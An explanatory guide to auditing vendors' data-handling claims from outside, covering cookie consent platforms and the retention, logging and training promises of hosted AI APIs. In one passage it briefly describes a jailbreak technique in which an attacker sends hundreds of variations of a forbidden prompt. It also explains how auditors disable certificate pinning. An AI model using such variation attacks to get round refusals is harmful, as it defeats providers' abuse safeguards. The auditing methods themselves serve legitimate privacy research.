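# Auditing vendors' data-handling claims from the outside: consent platforms and hosted AI services

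## What vendors declare and what an outsider can see

An observe-versus-declare audit compares a vendor's published statement of what its product does with data against the product's recorded behaviour. Privacy researchers have run such audits on consent management platforms (CMPs), the third-party code that shows a website's cookie banner, stores the visitor's choice and passes it to other companies on the page. These are mostly black-box audits, in which the auditor has no access to the vendor's systems and uses only what an ordinary visitor or customer can send, receive and record.

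Companies that sell access to AI models make similar claims. A hosted AI API runs a model on the provider's servers and answers requests sent over the network. Its documentation usually states how long the provider keeps customers' text, what it logs, and whether it uses the text to train later models. Customers with confidential material rely on these statements. Whether an outsider can check such claims depends mostly on where the relevant code runs, which is easiest to see by following one piece of data through each system.

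### A choice in a cookie banner

Many CMPs in Europe implement the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), the advertising industry's public specification for how companies record consent and pass it on. IAB Europe, a digital advertising trade association, has run the framework since 2018. Its participants are publishers, who operate the websites, CMPs, and the companies that deliver, measure or personalise advertising on those sites, which the framework calls "vendors". Vendors register their practices in a public Global Vendor List.

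When a visitor opens a news site, the browser requests the page from the publisher's server. The page then directs the browser to fetch the CMP's script, advertising code and measurement code from other servers. The visitor sees a single address, but *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) reports that a browser contacts tens or hundreds of other servers for almost any site.

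The CMP's script runs in the visitor's browser, where it draws the banner and turns the visitor's choice into a consent string, an encoded record that the TCF defines and the CMP stores on the device. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) describes the format used in version 1.1 of the framework. The string held the numbers of the advertising companies and purposes the visitor had accepted, along with the number of the CMP that wrote it, which anyone could look up in a public list. It was encoded in a slightly modified form of base64, a standard way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and the industry body supplied a script for decoding it. One string from the French site telerama.fr decoded to a creation time in November 2018, CMP number 139, consent to all five purposes that then existed, and a list of permitted companies numbered up to 556.

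The script then stores the string on the device, often in a cookie, a short piece of text that a site saves in the browser. Browsers stop one company from reading another's cookies, so the framework also needs a way to pass the string to other companies. According to Matte and colleagues, version 1.1 required every CMP to provide a function that other scripts on the page could call and a message channel for advertisements in separate frames. Companies that placed only a tracking pixel, an invisible image that triggers a request and cannot run code, could receive the string as a parameter in the request's web address. A shared cookie also carried a choice from one site to the next. The current rules, IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2026), provide only for consent that covers a single service or a group of sites under one owner.

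The technical details keep changing. IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026), a notice from July, gave CMPs until 23 October 2026 to put the latest disclosures on websites. But the consent string still sits on the visitor's device, and other companies still consult it before they act.

Much of this happens in real-time bidding, an automated auction in which advertisers compete for the space on a page as it loads. According to *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in adtech and upholds sanctions*, an account by the law firm Freshfields of litigation over the framework, the string travels with the bid requests so that each company can check whether it may lawfully process the data. Google, which depends on the string, serves personalised advertisements only if the visitor has agreed, among other things, to let it store or access information on the device and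 build an advertising profile, according to its *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF*.

An auditor can see most of what happens in the browser during this sequence, because the auditor's own machine runs the CMP's script, stores the consent string, and sends the requests. If the auditor clicks "reject" and the string records acceptance, the evidence of both is on that machine.

An auditor cannot see what happens to data after it reaches the first outside server. Cookie syncing, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, illustrates this limit. One tracking company makes the browser send a request to a second tracking company, with the first company's identifier for the visitor in the address. The second company reads its own cookie at the same time and so learns that the two identifiers belong to one person. An auditor can record that request, but the two companies can then merge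 their profiles of the visitor through a direct transfer between their servers, which the auditor cannot see because it doesn't pass through the browser.

The TCF requires some declarations that an outsider can check and some that an outsider can't. IAB Europe allows a CMP to generate a positive consent signal only after "a clear affirmative action taken by a user". An auditor can test that by loading a page, clicking nothing and looking for a consent string. Advertising companies must also declare the maximum time for which they store information on a visitor's device, and anyone can read a cookie's expiry date. But the same companies must declare how long they keep the data they have collected for each purpose. IAB Europe's *TCF* implementation FAQs give the example of a company that keeps data for 30 days for three purposes, 180 days for a fourth, and 360 days for a "special purpose",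 the framework's term for processing over which the visitor gets no choice. An auditor can't check the 180 days from the browser. This is the main difficulty in auditing AI services, but in web advertising it affects a smaller share of what the consent platform itself promises.

### A prompt sent to a hosted model

The second path also starts on the customer's side, in client software, which may be a chat application, a coding tool, or a program the customer's own developers wrote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the workflow of a typical application into eight stages in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, and the client handles most of them. The user enters a prompt. The client looks up which tools are available, such as a file search or a database query, combines this information with the prompt, and sends the result to the model. The model returns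 a plan for using the tools. The client runs them, sends the model a new prompt that includes their output, and displays the final answer. Some of these steps can repeat several times.

Client software is the part of the hosted service that most resembles a consent platform. If it runs on the auditor's own machine, the auditor can record its behaviour much as they would record a CMP's script. The client may send much more than the user typed, since tool output can include file contents. Some clients also send data other than prompts. The coding tool Claude Code, for example, can report usage statistics, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* treats separately from conversation text.

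The request then crosses the network encrypted. The auditor can often still read their own requests by using an intercepting proxy, a program on their machine that decrypts and records traffic between an application and its servers. They cannot see past the provider's front end, the servers that receive the request, decrypt it and route it onward. These servers may belong to another company. For example, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its United States and European regional addresses.

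From here until the model's reply comes back, an outsider depends on the provider's description. Microsoft states that the models it hosts in one of its services are stateless and store no prompts or outputs, and that a separate service screens both for harmful content if the customer has filtering switched on. The claim about storage covers only the models, and the system around them can still store a great deal. The processing that Microsoft lists around its hosted models includes keeping message histories, running batches of uploaded data, fine-tuning (adjusting a model on a customer's own examples), and having staff analyze prompts and replies for signs of abuse. A provider may also keep a prompt cache, which holds intermediate results so that it can answer faster when a new prompt begins like an earlier one.

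Safety checks are often why a vendor stores a request it would otherwise discard. Google says that automated classifiers look for suspicious activity on its ordinary models, that a detection may lead it to log the customer's prompts, and that authorised employees may then read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for customers with the strictest data terms assess each interaction separately, and previews a system that searches for patterns across related interactions. That search requires earlier text to be kept, either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. An outsider who sends one harmless prompt cannot tell which checks ran on it or whether any of them led to data being stored.

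If the provider trains on stored prompts and replies, it may collect them weeks or months later, filter them, and add them to the training data for a new model. None of this triggers an event on the customer's machine.

The customer gets back a reply or an error message after a measurable delay. These can serve as side channels, which are observable effects, such as response time or an advertiser's bid, that reveal something about hidden processing. If the provider's server fetches a web page for the model, the website's owner sees the request arrive, so an auditor who owns the site can observe one of the provider's outgoing connections. A successful reply is poor evidence of how the provider handled the data. In a passage on health records, Anthropic warns of its own API that "a request that succeeds isn't proof of coverage" by the contract that protects such records.

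On both paths, an outsider can see directly only as far as the first server that belongs to someone else. More of a CMP's promised behaviour takes place before that point. Its main promises concern the banner, the string and the signals that the string sends to others, and the code that carries out this behaviour runs largely in the auditor's browser. A hosted model runs none of its code there, and the main promises about it concern what the provider does after receiving the text. Auditors therefore need to know how much of the method of comparing observed behaviour with declared behaviour still works when the code runs on the vendor's server.

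### Retention, logging and training use

What an outsider can see may differ from one promise to another, and three promises are easy to confuse. Retention means keeping a customer's prompts or replies after the provider has answered the request. Logging means recording a request, and the record may hold its content or only metadata such as time, account and length. Training use means using customers' prompts or replies to build or adjust a model.

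A provider that says "we do not train on your data" may still keep the data, though a customer may well assume otherwise. OpenAI publishes a table of its API's functions with separate columns for training, for the logs it keeps to detect abuse, and for data it stores so that a feature can work. The training entry is "No" in every row, while the storage entries range from "None" to "Until deleted". Google promises never to train on the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring, but stores them for up to 30 or 90 days depending on the model. Anthropic commits never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission, which implies that it retains some. The providers disclose these practices, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* puts the promise about training directly above an account of the circumstances in which Google keeps customer data.

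Good evidence that a provider deletes every prompt immediately would largely rule out training on those prompts, because a provider usually has to keep a prompt until the training run begins. However, the provider could still take something from the text before deleting it, such as a summary or a quality rating, and train on that.

A provider that logs prompts is retaining them, but one that logs only the time, the account and the number of words could hold those records for years and still truthfully say that it keeps no prompts. Zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and replies after processing, usually with stated exceptions, therefore does not mean that the provider keeps no logs. OpenAI explains that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and that ZDR excludes customer content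 from those logs. A classifier's label can also disclose something about a prompt after the prompt has been deleted.

OpenAI says that under ZDR it does not retain prompts or responses after processing, its personnel cannot review the content, and it does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. Staff access is a separate matter from retention, because a provider could store text that no employee is able to open.

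Breaches of these claims would also leave different traces. Training changes a model, and if the provider later sells access to that model, the auditor can query it. The auditor can therefore plant a canary, a unique marker whose later appearance points to a single source, and look for it in the new model's output. Stored text is on disks that the auditor cannot read, and storing it may have no outward effect unless some feature of the service returns the text. A log of times and lengths is even harder to detect, because the provider can keep it indefinitely and never have a reason to show it to the customer.

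## Turning a vendor's claims into statements that can be tested

An auditor needs to know what would contradict a vendor's claims before recording anything. Vendors write their declarations for customers and regulators, so the auditor usually has to rewrite them as statements that a recording could prove false.

### A rule from the consent framework

IAB Europe's rules allow a CMP to generate a consent signal only after a clear affirmative act. This requirement is easy to rewrite as a testable statement because breaking it leaves a record. A single positive consent string found before any click contradicts the rule. Matte and colleagues call this violation "consent stored before choice".

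The test has some conditions that aren't in the rule. The auditor has to start with a clean browser, because a string left over from an earlier visit could record a real click. Under version 1.1 of the framework, this mattered even on a site the auditor had never opened, because the shared cookie could hold a choice made on another site. The auditor also has to decode the string, because a string that grants no permissions doesn't break the rule.

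Finding no positive consent string is much weaker evidence of compliance than finding one is of a violation, because the rule covers every page load on every site that uses the CMP, and an auditor can check only some of them.

Matte and colleagues also looked for positive consent strings stored after the visitor had refused, banners that offered no way to refuse, and options selected in advance. The last two tests rely on what the banner shows and take their standard from European law, including a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent. These two tests measure compliance with the law, which can differ from compliance with the vendor's own declaration. Matte and colleagues leave the final legal assessment to the courts.

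### ConsentChk's definitions

A TCF consent string records choices by company and purpose. Some banners also list individual cookies, and *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) builds a formal model around those lists. Its tool, ConsentChk, rejects every category of cookie the banner lets it reject, then compares the cookies the browser sends afterwards with the banner's list.

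The model identifies a cookie c by its name n, domain d and path p, and treats two cookies as the same if all three match. It ignores the cookie's value and expiry date, which can change over time. Each cookie on the banner's list is paired with the visitor's choice s, and P is the set of these pairs (c, s). Two further sets follow from P:

- A = {c | (c, s) ∈ P and s = consent}, the accepted cookies
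- R = {c | (c, s) ∈ P and s = no consent}, the rejected cookies

Any cookie that the site uses then falls into one of four cases.

| In symbols | Name | In words |
|---|---|---|
| c ∈ A and c ∉ R | Compliant use | The visitor accepted the cookie. |
| c ∉ A and c ∈ R | Ignored cookie rejection | The visitor rejected the cookie and the site used it anyway. |
| c ∉ A and c ∉ R | Undeclared cookie | The cookie is missing from the banner's list, so the visitor had no choice about it. |
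| c ∈ A and c ∈ R | Wrong, or ambiguous, cookie category | The cookie belongs to both an accepted and a rejected category. |

If a site lists one cookie as both "strictly necessary" and "targeting", a visitor who rejects targeting cookies has both accepted and rejected that cookie.

The results depend heavily on how "used" and "declared" are defined. Tang and colleagues count a cookie as used when the browser sends it to a server. A cookie that is only stored in the browser doesn't count, because a site can honour a refusal by blocking the outside scripts that would have used it, without deleting it.

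A cookie counts as declared if its name and domain match an entry on the list. Vendors often write names as patterns, so ConsentChk lets an "x" or "#" stand for any single character, and a single "#" at the end stand for any string of letters and digits. For example, the declared name "_gatxxx" covers a cookie called "_gat123". A declared domain also covers its subdomains. These rules greatly affect the results, because most of the violations the researchers found were undeclared cookies. If the matching is too strict, a badly written list will produce many violations.

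ConsentChk checks a site against a visitor's choice only if the browser has recorded that choice, the cookie matches the declaration, and the page is within the scope of the consent. A choice made on a.com applies to subpage.a.com but not to b.com. Because of the first condition, the vendor isn't blamed when the tool's own click fails to register. Tang and colleagues also warn that a "violation" in their sense need not break any law. The EU's data protection regulation, for instance, allows companies to process personal data on five grounds other than consent.

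The method works only where a vendor has published enough detail. Tang and colleagues chose the CMPs OneTrust, CookiePro and Cookiebot because all three supply both lists and declarations of cookies. They left out Osano, which had the largest market share in their comparison, because it lacked the declarations.

### What AI providers declared in late 2026

AI providers publish time limits, exceptions, and promises about staff access and training, usually across several documents, but nothing as detailed as a list of cookies. Anthropic gives its commercial customers a general article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and separate rules for its most capable models in *Covered Models* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Google's developer service, the Gemini API, has *Additional usage policies* and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), and Google's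 cloud platform has its own rules.

The developer of the Grok models appears in its documents as both xAI and SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* contains its ordinary terms. Its stricter promise is in a contract that the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas quotes in a *Provision record*.

| Service | What the provider keeps, and for how long | Staff access and training use | Main exceptions | Date of text |
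|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Staff access implied; no training unless the customer opts in | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Undated, after 24 September 2026 |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | No prompts or replies after processing | No staff review; no training unless the customer opts in | Images flagged as suspected child sexual abuse material, which staff review | 19 August 2026 |
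| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and replies, deleted within 30 days | No training without express permission | Flagged content up to 2 years, its safety scores up to 7, customer feedback 5 | Undated |
| Anthropic API, Covered Models | Prompts and replies for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag; no training without express permission | Flagged content and legal holds; temporary ZDR for eligible customers | In force from 9 June 2026; model list updated 9 November |
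| Google Gemini API, paid | Prompts, context and replies for 55 days | Authorised staff may read flagged content; no training | Projects with approved ZDR; requests that use Google Search, 30 days | Terms of 23 March 2026; policies undated |
| Google Gemini API, unpaid | Prompts, context and replies for 55 days for abuse monitoring | Human reviewers may read content; Google uses it to develop its products and AI | Paid terms on data use apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | As above |
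| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts behind suspicious activity, up to 90 days | Authorised staff may read them; no training | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Undated |
| xAI API | Prompts and replies, deleted within 30 days; under ZDR, on delivery of the reply | A limited number of staff, for example to investigate misuse | Legal duties, such as those over flagged content; written agreements | FAQ undated; contract of 11 May 2026 |

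Some of the documents are hard to reconcile. Anthropic tells developers in its technical documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. The general article allows it up to 30 days to delete the same content. A prompt found on Anthropic's servers after ten days would seem to contradict the first statement but not the second. It is safer for an auditor to test the weaker promise and report the discrepancy separately.

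Anthropic's models on Google's cloud present a similar difficulty. Anthropic says the data retained there stays in Google's cloud, while Google says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing of the data with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic inspects the data where it is stored, but a customer can't tell from outside whether it does.

### Anthropic's change of June 2026

The rules for Covered Models show how quickly the terms can change. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It has since extended the requirement to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. The change affected only organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already retained other customers' text.

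Anthropic's stated reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic also mentioned espionage and data extortion campaigns.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) described Anthropic as keeping this data "despite having zero data retention agreements with several enterprise customers". Anthropic's documentation makes the conflict look less stark. An organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) has to switch on retention in a particular workspace and accept the terms before it can use the new models there, and its other workspaces keep ZDR. The original promise therefore still applied to the older models but did not cover the new ones, although some customers may reasonably have expected it to.

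Many customers objected to these terms. Anthropic responded on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, reporting that companies in regulated industries found the models difficult to use under them. A company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend contracts. Some companies also have rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own staff to do any human review.

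Others feared that retention would lead to training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes companies that limited which models their employees could use. Anthropic denied that training was the motive and said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Both the fear and the denial concern training, which the 30-day rule neither permits nor reveals.

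Anthropic responded by developing a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models under ZDR. Two customers could therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same day under different promises, and an auditor would need to see the contract to know which promise to test.

### Observations that would refute the claims

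Storage claims are easiest to test where a feature of the service returns what it stored. For example, Google's Live API lets an application resume an interrupted conversation, and Google says it retains the conversation for up to 24 hours for this purpose. An auditor can try to resume a conversation after 25 hours. If the earlier conversation comes back, the claim is false. If it doesn't, Google may have deleted it or may only have disabled access to it.

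| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Can a customer make it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignores requests to store a reply when ZDR is on | The customer asks for storage and later retrieves the reply | Yes |
| Google retains a resumable Live API conversation for up to 24 hours | The conversation resumes with its earlier content after 25 hours | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses Fable 5 requests from ZDR organisations without retention or special authorisation | Such an organisation receives a reply | Yes |
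| xAI, under ZDR, deletes content and "transient storage or processing artifacts" on delivery | A later request runs faster because of a cached copy | Yes, if the auditor can rule out other causes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on API content, subject to the terms above | A canary sent only in prompts appears in a later model's output | Yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI delete ordinary API content within 30 days | The text surfaces later and no exception applies | **No such observation** |
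| OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies under ZDR | A hidden copy surfaces and no exception applies | **No such observation** |
| Only approved Anthropic reviewers can read retained text | Someone else reads it | **No such observation** |
| xAI cannot produce deleted content, even under subpoena | xAI produces it in a legal case | **No such observation**, though a court could make one |
| Google "may log" prompts after suspicious activity | None | **No such observation, even for an insider** |

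Most of the claims marked "no" are definite. An engineer with access to every disk could check whether OpenAI had deleted a log after 30 days, but a customer doesn't have that access. After SpaceXAI announced that it had wiped customers' data, Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify this independently.

The final claim in the table has a different defect, which no amount of access would fix. Google "may log" the prompt, so it complies with that declaration whether or not it does. The useful parts of the declaration are its limits, such as the 90 days and the ban on training, and the auditor should extract those and drop the rest. OpenAI's default terms have a milder form of the problem. OpenAI can keep logs beyond 30 days if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or third parties from harm, so a log found on day 60 would prove a breach only if keeping it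 was not reasonably necessary.

The auditor can't safely test every exception. Nobody can lawfully send OpenAI real abuse images to find out whether it keeps only those. The exception also covers innocent images that the classifier flags by mistake, because OpenAI's wording includes any image flagged as potential abuse material.

### Common errors in reading a declaration

Some audits fail because they test a claim the vendor never made. In *PSA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained that API logs remained after 30 days. A reply pointed out that the records customers can see are separate from the logs OpenAI keeps for abuse monitoring. The 30-day maximum applies to the abuse logs. OpenAI now promises to keep stored replies for "at least 30 days", so a reply that is still visible on day 40 does not contradict OpenAI's claims.

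Zero data retention can be misread in the same way, because the name sounds more absolute than the promises. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) defines it as leaving no trace of user data after the interaction. The paper compares Salesforce's and Microsoft's assistants using the vendors' literature and leaves empirical testing to future work. A prompt cache would break the promise under that definition. But Google states that its cache, which stays in working memory for up to 24 hours, "does not violate Zero Data Retention", and Anthropic promises only not to store prompts and replies "at rest" after it has returned the response. If a customer's request ran faster because of a prompt cached an hour earlier, that would be consistent with both promises but hard to reconcile with xAI's, which covers transient artifacts.

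Exceptions are easy to miss because vendors often put them far from the main promise. In OpenAI's table of API functions, the entry for stored data under the Responses function reads "None, see below for exceptions". According to the notes below the table, the function stores replies for 30 days by default. An auditor who read only the table and retrieved a reply the next day would mistakenly report a breach.

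Anthropic's ZDR can similarly mislead an auditor, because it doesn't cover file uploads or batch processing, yet Anthropic lets ZDR customers use both. A customer who uploads a file from a ZDR account and finds it still there a week later has only confirmed what the documentation already says. Anthropic does block most uncovered features for organisations that have set up its health-data arrangement, so an auditor used to that arrangement might wrongly expect an error here too.

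Either consumer or API terms can apply to the same program, depending on the account. Claude Code falls under the API's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement when a commercial organisation with ZDR uses it with an API key, but not when someone signs in with a personal Pro or Max subscription. The traffic might look similar in both cases, so the auditor has to record which account was used.

For the Gemini API, whether Google may use a prompt to develop its models depends on whether the customer's project has an active billing account and, for unpaid use, also on the customer's location. An auditor who planted canaries and later found them in a Gemini model would have confirmed Google's terms if the canaries were sent through an unpaid account in the United States, but refuted them if the account was paid.

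Finally, an auditor might compare a vendor's behaviour with terms that no longer apply. The 14 May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* did not mention logging paid customers' prompts to detect abuse. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a later notice from Google that such logging would start on 13 December 2024 and that the logs would be kept for 55 days. He could not tell whether the practice was new, and he remembered an earlier limit of 30 days but could not find it in writing. Google's current terms disclose the logging.

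Google's cloud documentation has also changed. An earlier version of its abuse monitoring page had a form that let customers opt out of ordinary prompt logging, but the current page does not. Many of these pages are undated and vendors revise them in place, so the auditor should save a copy on the day of the first request and check for changes until the test ends. For a 30-day deletion claim, that means checking for at least 30 days.

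## Capturing traffic and stored data under controlled conditions

The auditor can start recording after writing down the claim and saving the vendor's page. The record has to show what happened to the data, which code was responsible, and what the visitor had chosen by that point.

### Separate visits from a clean start

Each visit begins with a new browser profile, which holds no cookies, consent strings or cached files from earlier visits. The browser version should stay fixed, because an update can change how the browser treats cookies. In *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) blocked automatic updates to Firefox. They also switched off its tracking protection, which could have interfered with the requests they wanted to record.

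*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) followed a typical sequence of visits to measure how 10,000 popular websites used a set of advertising functions in Chrome. The crawler, a program that drives a browser through a list of sites, first loaded each page without interacting with it. It then looked for and clicked an "accept" button, cleared the cache and reloaded the page, so that scripts waiting for consent would run from the beginning. A second sequence did the same for refusal and searched "options" menus if the banner had no direct "reject" button.

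The visit after acceptance matters even if the claim is only about refusal. If the auditor's tools record no advertising traffic after acceptance, they may not be working, and finding none after refusal would then prove nothing.

Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, added a stage in which the visitor gives consent and later withdraws it. A person had to find the withdrawal option on each site, because sites put it in different places, while software saved cookies, requests, responses and screenshots.

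Phone apps need a different set-up. In *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*, Morel, Santos and colleagues ran Android apps on a software emulation of a Google Pixel 9 Pro, deleting each app after testing it. They recorded traffic for 40 seconds with the user's choice already stored. In a separate run, they cleared the choice, then recorded while the banner was open and for 20 seconds after answering it. The first run can show an app ignoring a stored refusal, and the second can show it sending data before the user has answered.

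### The consent string, storage and requests

An auditor can read the consent string the way an advertising company does, by calling the CMP's function, named `__tcfapi` in version 2 of the TCF. Matte and colleagues posed as an advertiser, injecting a script into the page and its embedded frames to call the function's predecessor, `__cmp`.

The function also reports what stage the banner has reached. According to the CMP InMobi, the status "tcloaded" means a valid string already exists and no banner is needed, while "useractioncomplete" means the visitor has used the banner and the CMP has created or updated the string. OneTrust's *IAB TCF Developer Guide* describes a third status, "cmpuishown", for when the banner is on screen. A string exists by then, but its consent signals are all false. If a clean profile reports "tcloaded" on its first visit, either the profile was not clean or something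 wrote a string without the visitor's input.

The auditor should also read the stored copies, because they may differ from what the function returns. The TCF doesn't specify where in the browser a CMP keeps the string, so the auditor has to search both cookies and local storage, a separate area where sites can save data. Android apps keep the choices in a preferences file on the phone. Morel and colleagues read two entries there, one for consent and one for "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing some data without consent.

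For every request, the auditor logs the time, destination, full address, headers, body and response. The body is easy to neglect, but POST requests can carry data there. Matte and colleagues found the consent string in the address of GET requests, the type a browser uses to fetch a page or image, on 764 of 1,426 sites, and in POST requests on 399 sites.

The log should also record which script started each request. Chrome's debugging interface provides some of this information directly. Where it didn't, Grib and colleagues wrapped the function they wanted to monitor. The wrapper ran the original function as usual and recorded its arguments, its result and the origin of the calling script. Their crawler paused each new frame until the wrapper was in place, so that the wrapper would also record early calls.

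This method identifies a script by the domain it came from. If a publisher pastes a vendor's code into its page, the code's actions appear in the log under the publisher's domain.

### Intercepting proxies and certificate pinning

A browser's developer tools show requests before they are encrypted, so they may be enough for auditing a web page. For a phone app or desktop program, the auditor usually needs an intercepting proxy. When an encrypted connection begins, the server normally presents a certificate that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. The app accepts the certificate if an authority on the device's trusted list has signed it.

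The auditor adds the proxy's certificate authority to the device's list of trusted authorities and routes the device's traffic through the proxy. When the app tries to reach a server, the proxy presents a certificate it has just made in that server's name, and the app accepts it. The proxy decrypts the request, records it, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way.

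Certificate pinning prevents an intercepting proxy from reading an app's traffic. The developer builds in the certificate or key that the app should expect, and the app rejects any other, even one signed by an authority that the device trusts. The proxy then logs a failed connection, which may show the auditor which server the app tried to contact but not what it was going to send.

Because the pinning check runs on the auditor's own device, the auditor can often disable it. Morel and colleagues did so with Objection, a tool that alters an app while it runs. Some apps detected this and crashed. The researchers restarted each of these apps up to twice before giving up on it, and could analyse 550 of their 576 apps in one stage and 513 in the other. The apps that protect their traffic most closely may be the most likely to drop out of such a sample.

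### Live sites and blank sites

Crawling live sites shows how a CMP behaves with the settings publishers choose, but it is hard to tell who is responsible for a violation. If the CMP records consent before the user clicks anything, its code may be faulty or the publisher may have misconfigured it. Matte and colleagues therefore treat the suspected violations they found as the joint responsibility of the CMP and the publisher.

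To exclude the publisher's influence, Toth and colleagues created an empty website for each of ten consent services from five CMPs (Quantcast, OneTrust's CookiePro brand, Cookiebot, Crownpeak and Cookie Script). They followed each vendor's instructions, kept the default settings, and recorded what happened when the page loaded, after they accepted everything, and after they refused everything. The pages had no advertising or analytics of their own, so any such traffic had to come from the consent service or from something it loaded.

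Quantcast's free service sent ten requests to six subdomains. In January 2021, one of these requests fetched a tracking pixel, and the response set a one-year cookie called "mc" before the visitor had touched the banner. The cookie's value differed between two browser sessions, which suggests that it identified the visitor rather than just storing a setting. After Quantcast changed the script on 5 March 2021, the cookie appeared only if the visitor consented.

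The researchers could find no explanation except that Quantcast supplied its audience measurement product in the same code as the banner. On a live site, an auditor could easily have concluded that the publisher had installed the measurement product separately, but the blank page ruled that out.

The result for Cookie Script's free service was less serious. The banner itself made no tracking requests, but it linked to a report on the cookies that Cookie Script's scanner had found on the site. If a visitor opened that report, it made 41 third-party requests and set six cookies without consent. Toth and colleagues reported finding tracking tools only in these two vendors' products.

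The empty sites were also a good test of the vendors' cookie scanners, because there were no cookies to find. Cookiebot's scanner reported its own consent cookie on a page without Cookiebot installed. CookiePro's scanner found no cookies but labelled the site "High Risk" for having no banner or privacy notice.

A blank site has no advertising scripts, so the auditor can't see whether the CMP would block them after a refusal unless the auditor adds some. The results also apply only to the settings tested. And the auditor has to become a customer, which some vendors won't allow. OneTrust and LiveRamp declined to give the researchers access to paid services, although the researchers later bought one of OneTrust's through its website. An auditor who finds a violation on live sites can try to reproduce it on a blank one. If it persists with default settings, the publisher's configuration is an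 unlikely cause.

### Locations, repeated runs and controls

CMPs often choose which banner to show based on the visitor's apparent location, so an audit result applies to the location the auditor connected from. Tang and colleagues visited the same sites through proxies in eight locations and found, on average, almost 12 more cookies per site when connecting from the United States than from the EU. Their proxies ran at commercial cloud providers, and a site may treat a cloud address differently from a home connection. On a phone, the auditor also has to set the GPS position.

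Pages change from one load to the next, partly because their advertisements change. Tang and colleagues crawled their sites ten times within a week, and Grib and colleagues crawled weekly for more than six months. If a violation occurs independently on a fraction *p* of page loads, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* loads is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A violation that occurs on one load in five has a 20% chance of being seen in one visit and an 89% chance in ten. Even if a violation occurs on a quarter of loads, ten visits would miss it about 6% of the time.

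Control runs can help with mistakes in the measuring tool, which repetition doesn't correct. The simplest control is a page or device without the vendor's code, which shows what the browser or phone sends by itself. As a more elaborate control, Grib and colleagues ran their crawler in Firefox, which by default gives each third party a separate set of cookies on each site, so they expected to find no third-party cookies shared across sites. The tool reported some on about 2.5% of sites. When they checked these cases by hand, they found that the tool had, for example, treated a zoom.com cookie on zoom.us as belonging to another company. They concluded that the same error might affect their Chrome results.

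An auditor can trace particular data with canaries, which are random markers planted in places the vendor's code might read, such as a form field, a cookie or a file. The auditor then searches all outgoing traffic for these markers. If each run and each location has its own marker, a match identifies exactly where the data came from. Matte and colleagues did something similar by placing a shared consent cookie in a clean browser and then asking the CMP for the visitor's consent. If the CMP returned the planted string, it was reading the shared cookie. Morel and colleagues instead searched for identifiers already on the phone, including its advertising ID, phone number and location.

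A marker may leave the device in another form. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the same marker can appear in three different ways depending on its position in the message. Some advertising companies hash email addresses, converting them into a fixed-length code that can't easily be reversed. The auditor can calculate the expected code and search for it, unless the company adds a secret value before hashing.

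The Quantcast case also shows why the auditor needs to preserve evidence. Anyone who tested the service after 5 March 2021 would have failed to reproduce the earlier result, although both recordings were correct. The auditor should save the vendor's script with its version number and a hash of the file, which would reveal any later change to it. The auditor should keep these with the raw log, the browser version, the location, the time and the saved copy of the vendor's documentation. A summary alone would not let the vendor or another researcher check whether the auditor had decoded the data correctly.

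### From a request to a verdict

Suppose an auditor loads a news site in a clean profile and clicks nothing. The log shows a GET request to an advertising company with this parameter in its address:

`gdpr_consent=BOX5uluOX5uluCLAAAENB6-AAAAizAAA`

The request is hypothetical, but the string is the one from telerama.fr mentioned earlier, in the version 1.1 format. Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, written as six binary digits, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on.

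| Characters | Field | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Format version | 1 |
| OX5ulu | Created | 27 November 2018, 17:24:14 |
| OX5ulu | Last updated | The same time |
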